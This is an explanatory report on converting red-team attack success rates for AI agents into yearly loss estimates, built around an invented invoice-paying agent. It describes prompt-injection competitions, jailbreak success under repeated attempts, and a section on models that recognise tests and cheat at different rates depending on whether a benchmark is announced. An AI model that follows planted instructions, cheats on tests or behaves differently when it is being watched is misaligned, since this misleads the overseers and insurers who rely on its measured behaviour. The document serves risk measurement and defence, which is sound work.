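# Converting red team findings into quantitative risk estimates for deployed AI models

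## What red teams report and what a risk estimate needs

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. The nearest equivalent in computer security is penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own network. AI developers and their customers now red team language models and agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill. The attackers write inputs to try to make the system do something its owner has forbidden, and they record what it does.

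Risk estimation aims instead to work out how much harm to expect from a deployed system over a year and how bad a bad year could be. For older technologies, analysts can usually start from records of past losses, but AI agents have few such records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with authors from insurers, brokers and AI laboratories, therefore proposes that insurers use test results, including those from red teaming, to make up for the missing claims data. However, red team results are not expressed as yearly losses, and converting them requires several quantities that red teams do not measure.

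### What a red team hands over

Red teams usually deliver transcripts of their attempts, a ranked list of findings and an attack success rate. A transcript of a failure proves that the failure is possible and often gives an engineer enough detail to fix the weakness. The ranking, typically high, medium or low, helps the owner decide what to fix first. An analyst cannot add up either one over a year, because the labels are not quantities and a transcript of one failure does not show how often it will recur.

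The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge marks as producing the forbidden behaviour. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the judge as a function that takes the system's response and returns one for success and zero for failure. They describe a shift from red teaming that looks for weaknesses to red teaming that counts successes, and they doubt many of the comparisons people draw from the counts. Counting successes is nonetheless widespread, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats the ASR as the field's standard metric.

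*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition. The 464 participants tried to misdirect agents by planting instructions in the emails, web pages and files that the agents read. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. The ASR for a single model can also vary widely between tasks. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

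A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to handle invoices (all figures here are invented). The agent reads 2 million supplier documents a year and can release payments. Before launch, a red team picks 50 goals, each a payment the agent should refuse, and tries each goal 20 times on a test copy of the system. An automated judge marks 55 of the 1,000 attempts as successes, so the ASR is 5.5%.

Even as a description of the test, that figure is incomplete, because it doesn't show how the 55 successes were spread across the 50 goals. They could all come from three goals on which the attacks nearly always succeed, or they could cover all 50 goals, with one success on most of them. The share of goals that the team reached at least once in 20 attempts (written ASR@20) could therefore be anything from 6% to 100%.

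### Why 5.5% is not an amount of harm

Multiplying 5.5% by 2 million documents gives 110,000 fraudulent payments a year, but this unrealistically treats every supplier as an attacker. If one document in a thousand were hostile, there would be 110 successful attacks a year. If one in a million were, there would be roughly one every nine years. The red team's results don't help to choose between these cases, because its 1,000 attempts reflect its budget rather than how often real attacks occur.

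The same goes for the competition. Its participants had three weeks and a prize pool of $40,000, could see the agent's conversation before writing the attack, and knew which action they had to provoke. Real attackers rarely know so much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, and say they are not real-world attack frequencies.

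A success in the judge's sense may also cost nobody anything. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, treats failure and harm as different events and illustrates the gap with an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, a planted note caused the agent to request a refund above its limit. The company in the example then adds a check on its own server, outside the model's control. The attack still makes the agent request the refund, but none of 60 forced requests leads to a payment. A red team that scored the agent's requests would see no improvement, although the company's prospects of losing money had changed a good deal. (They had not fallen to zero: no payments in 60 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 6%.)

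Public claims of success need the same care. In 2026 a researcher presented outputs as evidence of a successful attack on Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some did not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but the distinction it drew is sound, because a forbidden answer does harm only if it lets someone do what they otherwise could not.

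The ASR also ignores the size of the loss, so a duplicate payment of $40 counts the same as a transfer of $4 million. Trout and colleagues think red teaming is most useful for estimating severity. In their scheme, it marks the upper end of how badly the system can fail, while tests under ordinary conditions supply the probability of failure. Both uses have limits for an agent that criminals want to rob. The worst result a red team finds is a lower bound on the worst possible result, and it is also an upper bound only if something outside the model, such as a bank's payment limit, rules out anything larger. Tests under ordinary conditions include no attackers, so they cannot show how often attacks will happen.

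### Risk as a distribution of yearly losses

Insurers and engineers define the risk from a system as the range of losses it might cause over a stated period, with a probability for each. They build that range from three quantities. Exposure is the amount of activity or value that could suffer a loss, in a stated unit. For the invoice agent, the natural unit is a document read, though dollars paid out would also work. Trout and colleagues complain that insurers usually use a company's size or revenue instead, which cannot distinguish a firm that occasionally summarises documents from one that runs fleets of agents. Frequency is the number of loss events in the period, and severity is the size of the loss from one event.

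Actuaries combine frequency and severity in a sum. Let N be the number of loss events in a year and X1, X2 and so on the size of each. The year's total is

S = X1 + X2 + ... + XN

N is also uncertain, so both the number of terms and their sizes vary from year to year. *GEMAct* (2023), a paper on software for insurance modelling, notes that this is usually called the frequency-severity model. It is appealing because an analyst can study frequency and severity separately. If the invoice agent reads twice as many documents, N should rise, but the X's need not change. If the company raises the limit on a single payment, the X's may rise without any change in N.

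The average total follows in two steps. In a year with exactly n events, the expected total is n times the average severity, E[X]. Averaging over all possible values of n then gives

E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

The expected annual loss is the average of all possible yearly losses, weighted by their probability. For example, an average of 4 thefts a year, with an average loss of $25,000 each, gives an expected annual loss of $100,000.

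*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, sets out the conditions this result depends on. The severities must all come from one distribution and be independent of the number of events. The textbook also assumes that the losses are independent of one another, which affects the spread of the total but not its average.

Attackers can easily break the second condition. Suppose that half of all years are quiet, with 2 thefts of $10,000 each, and half are busy, with 18 thefts of $50,000 each, because a method that works has spread among thieves and they have grown bolder. Multiplying the average count, 10, by the average of the two sizes, $30,000, gives $300,000. But the yearly totals are $20,000 and $900,000, which average $460,000. An analyst with many years of data could pool all the thefts, find a mean of $46,000 per theft, and multiply it by 10 to get the right average. An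 analyst who had seen only a quiet year would estimate $20,000, which is too low by a factor of 23.

### Why the average is not enough

Two companies can have the same expected annual loss and very different risks. Say that company A suffers 100 thefts a year on average, at $1,000 each, and company B suffers one theft every 20 years on average, at $2 million. Both expect to lose $100,000 a year. The textbook's formula for the variance of the total is

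Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + E[X]² × Var(N)

If thefts occur independently and at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the yearly total is $10,000 for company A and about $447,000 for company B. In 95 years out of 100, company B loses nothing, and its managers may well conclude that it has no problem.

A loss exceedance curve shows the difference by plotting the probability that the year's loss is greater than each amount. The loss with a 2% chance of being exceeded is about $120,000 for company A and $2 million for company B. The expected annual loss can still be calculated from the curve because, as Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals What Is AAL* explains, it is the mean of the distribution that the curve displays. Analysts often restate the probabilities as return periods, so a loss with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year becomes a 50-year loss. Such losses can still occur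 less than 50 years apart.

Verisk, which builds catastrophe models for insurers, distinguishes two kinds of exceedance curve: the aggregate curve, for the total of all events in a year, and the occurrence curve, for the largest single event. Company A's aggregate curve is centred near $100,000, while its occurrence curve drops to zero at $1,000. An insurer that pays only for the part of each theft above $5,000 would never pay company A anything, but it could wrongly expect large payouts if it used the aggregate curve.

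The shape of the curve also determines how much money someone has to hold in reserve. In electricity networks, for example, risks with similar expected losses can require very different amounts of capital because their extreme losses differ (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management*).

### From an attempt to a portfolio

Getting from the red team's 55 successes to a curve of this kind means passing through six links.

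| Link | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | One input meant to cause the forbidden behaviour | One deceptive document |
| Campaign | A series of attempts by one attacker at one goal | A fraudster keeps sending documents until one works or the effort stops paying |
| Loss event | A success that gets past the remaining controls and costs somebody something | Money reaches the wrong account |
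| Loss | The size of that cost | The payment, less whatever the bank recovers, plus the cost of the investigation |
| Annual total | The sum of the year's losses | S for this company |
| Portfolio | The annual totals of many deployments together | An insurer's customers who run similar agents |

The red team's work falls at the top of this table. It made attempts, and by trying each goal 20 times it imitated campaigns of a fixed length, though real fraudsters have no reason to stop at 20 tries. Srivastava writes the expected loss from misuse as a product of three terms: the probability of an attempt, the probability of success given an attempt and the controls in place, and the average severity of a success. Red team evidence bears mainly on the probability of success. Srivastava also points out that the probability of an attempt changes because attackers respond to the system and its controls.

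Expected losses can be added across deployments whether or not the losses are related, but points on exceedance curves cannot. Verisk says a common error is to add the 1% loss for hurricanes to the 1% loss for earthquakes and call the result the 1% loss for both. Similarly, separate curves for a hundred companies whose agents run on the same model don't show whether the companies would have their worst years together or in a hundred different years.

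### Who wants the number

The company that runs the agent is the first to need a risk estimate, to decide whether to deploy at all. It can compare the expected annual loss with the cost of the labour the agent saves, then use the extreme losses at the far end of the curve to check that it would survive a bad year. If it is considering a safeguard, such as human sign-off on large payments, it needs the difference between the estimates with and without that safeguard. A bias that affects both estimates equally may have little effect on the comparison.

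Insurers want a risk estimate so they can set a price. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. An insurer needs the whole loss curve because it promises to pay in bad years as well as average ones. Because it lacks claims data, it has to start from the customer's exposure.

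Regulators could use a risk estimate to set a legal threshold. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies limit a model's capabilities, which are a source of risk, rather than the risk itself. They prefer claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in damage a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit and which later events can contradict. Their precedent is the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A comparable rule for payment agents would first need a unit of exposure to replace the flight hour, perhaps a million documents read, and a definition of the failures it covers.

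## Checking what an attack success rate measures

Before anyone multiplies the invoice agent's 5.5% by a number of attacks, they need to know what that rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds in some wider population of attacks, much as a poll estimates how an electorate will vote. Three choices define that population. The success criterion determines which responses count as undesirable. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions cover what attackers know, what resources they have and how the system is set up.

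If the invoice agent's red team chose its 50 goals because they seemed interesting, it did not sample them from any distribution. The 5.5% attack success rate then correctly describes the team's 1,000 attempts, but it applies more widely only if someone can show that the 50 goals resemble what fraudsters want.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A comparison of three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this requirement, however large the trial. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test measures the quantity it is supposed to measure.

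Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and co-authors on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The paper reported an ASR of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. But the older method was scored on a single response per goal, while the new one was scored on the most promising of 392. If each response independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models and found that the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, so most of the new method's apparent advantage came from having more attempts per goal.

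An insurer can easily make the same mistake. If one applicant reports a 5.5% attack success rate per attempt and another reports an ASR@20 of 60%, the insurer cannot tell from those figures which agent is safer. Both figures could even come from the same agent.

An ASR can be invalid because some of the attack goals aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreaking study and found that many were harmless, including a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category. A red team would inflate the invoice agent's ASR in the same way if its goals included payments that the company wouldn't mind.

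### What counts as a success

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the others borrowed a definition or let the judge decide what counted as harm.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving the same 2,080 responses to eight automated judges. The responses came from two attacks on two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One judge searched for refusal phrases, three were safety classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different prompts. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to the less effective attack by hand.

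That attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3 according to the hand labels, a difference well within chance. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation classifier reversed the order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3.

The judges disagree partly about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two classifiers flagged as violent and two other judges accepted as parody. Other disagreements come from errors, as when OpenAI's classifier, which saw only the response, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The ASR also depends on the cutoff. For one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only a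 5 did. Wan and colleagues don't claim their own labels are the truth, because one person assigned them using one criterion.

Payments are easier to judge than fake news, because a ledger shows whether money moved. The company still has to decide whether to count a payment as a successful attack if it is waiting for human approval, or if the bank reverses it an hour later. For a loss estimate, the most useful criterion is the one closest to an actual loss.

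### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once the criterion is settled, an analyst can measure how often the judge misapplies it. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. The observed rate is a mixture of hits and false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

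Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the invoice agent's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 (both invented). The true success rate is then (0.055 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.88, or about 4.0%, so about 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. The judge correctly labeled 36 of these as successes, but it also labeled 19 of the 960 failures as successes. False alarms therefore make up about a third of the 55 reported successes, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%, because failures are so much more common than successes.

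For the same reason, the corrected ASR depends heavily on the judge's specificity, which the company also has to estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of responses whose true labels are known. Suppose the company's calibration set contains 50 real successes, of which the judge caught 45, and 200 real failures, of which it wrongly flagged 4. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is then 0.8% to 5.0%. Even with the sensitivity held at 0.90, the corrected ASR could be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.3%. Because the judge marked only 55 responses as successes, it may be simpler to have a person reread them all and check a sample of the other 945 to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

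*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 13 of the 48 successes in the hand labels and added 45 false ones, which makes the denominator only about 0.23. Its overall ASR was still 5.6%, not far from the 4.6% in the hand labels, because the 45 false successes roughly offset the 35 it missed.

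Reusing a correction on another system is even riskier. Based on the same hand labels, the classifier's false-alarm rate was about 2% on Llama 2 and 7% on Llama 3. An analyst who calibrated it on Llama 2 and applied the correction to Llama 3 would estimate the true rate at about 18%, while the rate based on hand labels was 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and, where it matters, for each attack method. An insurer that uses one judge for all its applicants would have to recalibrate it for each agent.

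### How instructions steer the findings

What the attackers try depends partly on what they were told to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red teaming exercises and methods, with instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some covered bad behaviour of any kind without being more specific, while others named one area of risk and broke it down into categories.

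They then tested whether such differences affect the results. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human red teamers and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used each of the 45 versions to attack five open-weight models. It made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results.

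| Feature of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by an estimated factor of 1.24. A typical change of target model shifted them by an estimated factor of 1.31, so the kind of harm mattered nearly as much as the target model.

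The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on the kind of harm. Examples appeared in either every version of a template or none, so other features of those templates could explain the difference. The attackers were also AI models, and people may respond to instructions differently. The main patterns recurred when the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

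Feffer and colleagues conclude that an ASR published without its instructions is uninterpretable. That may be a little strong, but a company that wanted a low ASR could leave the examples out of its instructions, and an insurer who saw only the rate wouldn't know. Narrow instructions create a similar problem. If the invoice agent's red team looks only for changed bank details, its findings provide no evidence about duplicate invoices.

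### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the company fixes the weaknesses and repeats the 1,000 attempts, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which that chance is at least 5%, which is roughly 3/n. For 1,000 attempts, the bound is 0.3%.

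An analyst who wants a single best guess can use Laplace's rule, which estimates the rate after s successes in n attempts as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in 1,000 attempts, Laplace's rule gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. This is the average of the rates that remain plausible after the test, assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand. Other starting assumptions give different estimates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) handles zero counts by adding half a success and one attempt, which halves the estimate to 0.05%. The choice matters a lot when there are no successes, but hardly at all when there are many. With 55 successes in 1,000 attempts, Laplace's rule gives 5.6%, close to the observed 5.5%.

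If the agent received 2,000 hostile documents a year, the upper bound would imply up to 6 successful attacks, Laplace's rule 2 and the variant 1. Expected annual loss is an average, so using the upper bound would overstate it. The bound is better suited to checking whether the company could cope if the agent had done well in the test by chance.

Even 0.3% may be too low, because that bound is valid only if the 1,000 attempts were independent. The red team made 20 attempts at each of 50 goals, and an agent that has refused a particular payment 19 times will probably refuse it again. In the extreme case, all attempts at a goal have the same outcome, so the test contains only 50 independent observations and the bound rises to about 6%.

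The upper bound and Laplace's rule apply only to the population of attacks that the red team drew from, so neither helps if real attacks are different. Suppose 10% of real attacks use a method nobody on the team thought of, and it works half the time. The true success rate is then at least 5%, but another 10,000 failed attempts using the team's existing methods would lower the bound to 0.03%. Real attackers also have a reason to look for methods the team missed.

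Tests that differ from real use can give misleading estimates even when nobody is attacking. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use. One used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took a representative sample of real conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, forecasts from the representative sample got the direction of change right in 12 cases out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for the difficult prompts. But the representative sample still led to one kind of cheating being underestimated by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. The method also requires an archive of past conversations, and the company has no comparable archive of attacks on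 its invoice agent.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and details such as suppliers with no payment history can easily reveal that a payment system is a test copy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has found that such suspicions are common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests of new models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This was an alignment test, which examines what a model does of its own accord, and no outsider was trying to manipulate the model. An insurer therefore can't use the figure to estimate how often a model notices a red team, or to judge whether noticing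 would change the ASR.

It isn't even clear which way the effect goes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one test, but in only 7% when the prompt began by announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. These results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If models resist attacks better when they suspect a test, a red team's ASR will be too low.

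Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They studied how agents react to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, and all six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The models' guesses about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than their awareness of being tested.

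Developers publish little evidence on how models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but gives almost no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. Without such an estimate, an analyst has no basis for adjusting an attack success rate up or down.

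A red team can measure part of the effect that recognising a test has on a model's attack success rate. It could plant the same attacks in copies of genuine invoices and in obviously artificial ones, then compare the two rates. A lower rate on the artificial invoices needs careful interpretation. The model may have recognised the invoices as fraudulent, an ability that will be just as useful after launch, or it may only have recognised the test environment, which will not help.

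### What the red team has to record

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems with coherence and validity often can't be fixed afterwards unless the experimenters kept very detailed logs. The red team should therefore save every attempt separately, with its goal, input, response and verdict. It also needs to record the facts below, shown with invented entries for the invoice agent.

| Fact | Example of a usable entry |
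|---|---|
| Goals and how the team sampled them | Fraud investigators listed 120 payments the agent should refuse, grouped by type of fraud. The team drew 50 at random and kept the full list. |
| Attempts per goal | 20 for every goal, including those reached early. The ASR is per attempt, and the log also gives the ASR@20. |
| Attacker effort | Three people for two weeks, with experience of invoice fraud. They could see the agent's replies but not its internal instructions. The team's own written instructions are attached. |
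| System configuration | Model version, internal instructions, tools, payment limit and approval rules on the test date, with a list of differences from the live system. |
| Success criterion and judge accuracy | A success is a payment released without human approval. The judge caught 45 of 50 known successes and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 known failures, all from this agent. The judge's prompt, model version and cutoff are attached. |

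According to the entry for attempts, the team kept trying a goal after reaching it. If the team had stopped at the first success, it would have made fewer attempts at easy goals than at hard ones, and the pooled ASR would give the hard goals more weight. The configuration entry needs updating whenever the company changes the model or its permissions, because the old ASR applies to a system no longer in use.

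## From one attempt to many attempts and many users

After correction for the judge's mistakes, the invoice agent's attack success rate is about 4% per attempt. A fraudster who fails once can send another document, so an analyst also needs the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

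With a per-attempt success rate of p = 4%, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and practically 100% in 1,000. The formula is right for a single goal with a known success rate, but not when p is the average rate across goals that differ in difficulty.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose attacks on five of the red team's 50 goals succeed 40% of the time, and attacks on the other 45 never succeed. The average success rate is still 4%. But 20 attempts per goal will almost certainly reach all five easy goals and none of the others, so ASR@20 is 10%, not the 56% it would be if every goal had a 4% success rate. More attempts won't raise it. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, calculating ASR@N from the average rate gives too high a figure for any N above 1, because some of the extra attempts go to goals the attacker has already reached.

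Real goals seldom fall into such clear groups. Statisticians often describe a spread of success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). Beta(0.2, 4.8) has a mean of 4%, but 58% of goals have a success rate below 1%, and about 5% have a rate above 20%. ASR@20 is then 29% and ASR@1000 is 66%.

The red team's log can help distinguish these cases. If all 50 goals were equally hard, the red team should achieve about 28 of them with 20 attempts at each. If the goals' success rates follow Beta(0.2, 4.8), the expected number is 14 or 15.

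### Predicting a long campaign from a short test

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to predict ASR@N for campaigns much longer than the test. They start from the number of successes, k, in n attempts at each goal. For any given α and β, the probability of that count is

Pr(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

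where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and B is the beta function, a standard integral. Multiplying these probabilities over all goals gives the likelihood of the whole test result. A computer then searches for the α and β that make the likelihood as large as possible.

The likelihood allows for a range of small true rates when a goal has a count of zero. Using k/n as each goal's true rate in the first formula would be simpler, but it would set the rate of any such goal to zero, as if the goal were impossible. A goal with a true rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of yielding no successes in 100 attempts, yet 1,000 attempts would reach it 63% of the time.

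Once α and β are known, a scaling law gives the share of goals that attackers have still not reached after a large number of attempts:

1 − ASR@N ≈ c × N^(−α), where c = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The parameter α sets the speed. At α = 1, attackers halve the unreached share by doubling their attempts. At α = 0.2, they need 32 times as many attempts to do the same. (Feng and colleagues remark that a small α means rapidly growing risk, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

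The constant c depends on both fitted parameters, so errors in either one affect it. However, the test has already measured ASR@n directly. Dividing the scaling law at N by the same law at n removes c and leaves what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If the invoice agent has an ASR@20 of 29% and α is 0.2, the predicted ASR@1000 is 1 − 0.71 × 0.02^0.2, or about 68%. The exact figure for the Beta distribution is 66%. The two differ slightly because the scaling law is less accurate for N as low as 20, and the paper includes a correction that removes most of the difference.

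Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The largest error in any of the 12 combinations was about 6 points. With only 40 requests, the average error was still fairly low at 2.9 points, which is encouraging for a red team with 50 goals.

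The experiments also show that a ranking based on single attempts can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write attacks did better on the first attempt than simple random changes to the text. The random changes overtook it by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. An insurer that compared two agents only by their ASR per attempt could similarly misjudge which is more vulnerable to repeated attacks.

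Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already tried a similar approach in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They fitted a Beta distribution to counts of successes in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking, to replace the common practice of fitting a straight line to success rates on logarithmic scales. The points on such a line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much less certain than others. The extrapolated line often predicted success rates above 100%.

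Kazdan and colleagues also recommend making more attempts at the goals with the fewest successes, because the outcome of a long campaign depends almost entirely on the hardest goals. Uneven numbers of attempts make the raw ASR harder to interpret, but the likelihood can account for them.

### Goals that attackers can never reach

A Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so its forecast always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. In a payment system, the assumption that every goal can succeed is often false. If the bank refuses all transfers to a certain country, no document can make the agent complete one.

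The last column of the table below describes an invoice agent for which such controls make 40% of the goals impossible. Success rates for the remaining 60% follow Beta(0.45, 6.3). The average rate across all goals is still 4%.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 4% | Beta(0.2, 4.8) | 40% impossible, the rest Beta(0.45, 6.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 20 | 56% | 29% | 29% |
| 100 | 98% | 47% | 43% |
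| 1,000 | 100% | 66% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 79% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 60% |

With 20 attempts per goal, the last two columns look the same. An analyst who fitted a Beta distribution to the agent in the last column would therefore get roughly Beta(0.2, 4.8). The forecast for 10,000 attempts would be 79%, but the true figure is 58% and cannot exceed 60% with any number of attempts. Even 100 attempts per goal would separate the two cases by only about two goals out of 50.

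It is better to identify the impossible goals from the payment system's design, fit the Beta distribution to the rest, and multiply the forecast by the share of goals that are possible. Attack data alone can't show which goals are impossible, because a goal that no attempt has achieved may just be very hard.

A later test found another reason the Beta forecast can fail. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) fitted several laws to 100 attempts per request and compared their forecasts with up to 10,000 attempts on two small Qwen models. The Beta law's forecast of the share of requests still unbroken was off by a factor of about 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other, compared with about 1.2 for a law in which success rates follow a roughly log-normal distribution.

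Biroli's data did not follow a fixed power law. The exponent kept rising as attempts accumulated, so a Beta forecast would overstate the share of requests still unbroken. Impossible goals cause the opposite error. Under stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after all 10,000 attempts, and these may have been impossible or just very hard. The log-normal law can't distinguish between the two, because it also assumes that every request eventually breaks.

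A small set of goals can also distort the curve, because once attackers have reached all but the hardest goal, the rest of the curve depends on that goal alone. Biroli argues that this effect probably caused a sudden acceleration reported in earlier work. A red team with 50 goals could easily mistake a similar acceleration for a property of the agent.

All these forecasts assume that each attempt is a fresh draw from the same attack method, so they don't apply to an attacker who reads the agent's refusal and changes the next document accordingly.

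### One persistent attacker or a thousand brief ones

ASR@N describes one attacker who makes up to N attempts at one goal, not N people who each try once. The next table divides 1,000 attempts among different numbers of attackers. Success rates follow Beta(0.2, 4.8), and each attacker picks a goal at random and stops after succeeding.

| Who makes the attempts | Chance that each attacker succeeds | Expected number of successful attackers |
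|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attackers, one attempt each | 4% | 40 |
| 50 attackers, up to 20 attempts each | 29% | 14.5 |
| One attacker, up to 1,000 attempts | 66% | 0.66 |

An analyst who knew only that the agent would receive up to 1,000 hostile documents could therefore be wrong about the number of successful thieves by a factor of 60. To estimate frequency, the analyst needs to know how many campaigns there will be and how long each will last.

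When each attacker tries only once, the expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the average success rate, however much difficulty varies between goals. With 1,000 attackers and an average rate of 4%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96^1000, which is almost 1. This formula works with the average rate because each attempt is at a newly drawn goal.

If attackers don't stop after succeeding, the expected number of thefts is 40 in all three rows. But the bad years are much worse with a single attacker, who would steal nothing a third of the time and could steal hundreds of times if the goal turned out to be easy.

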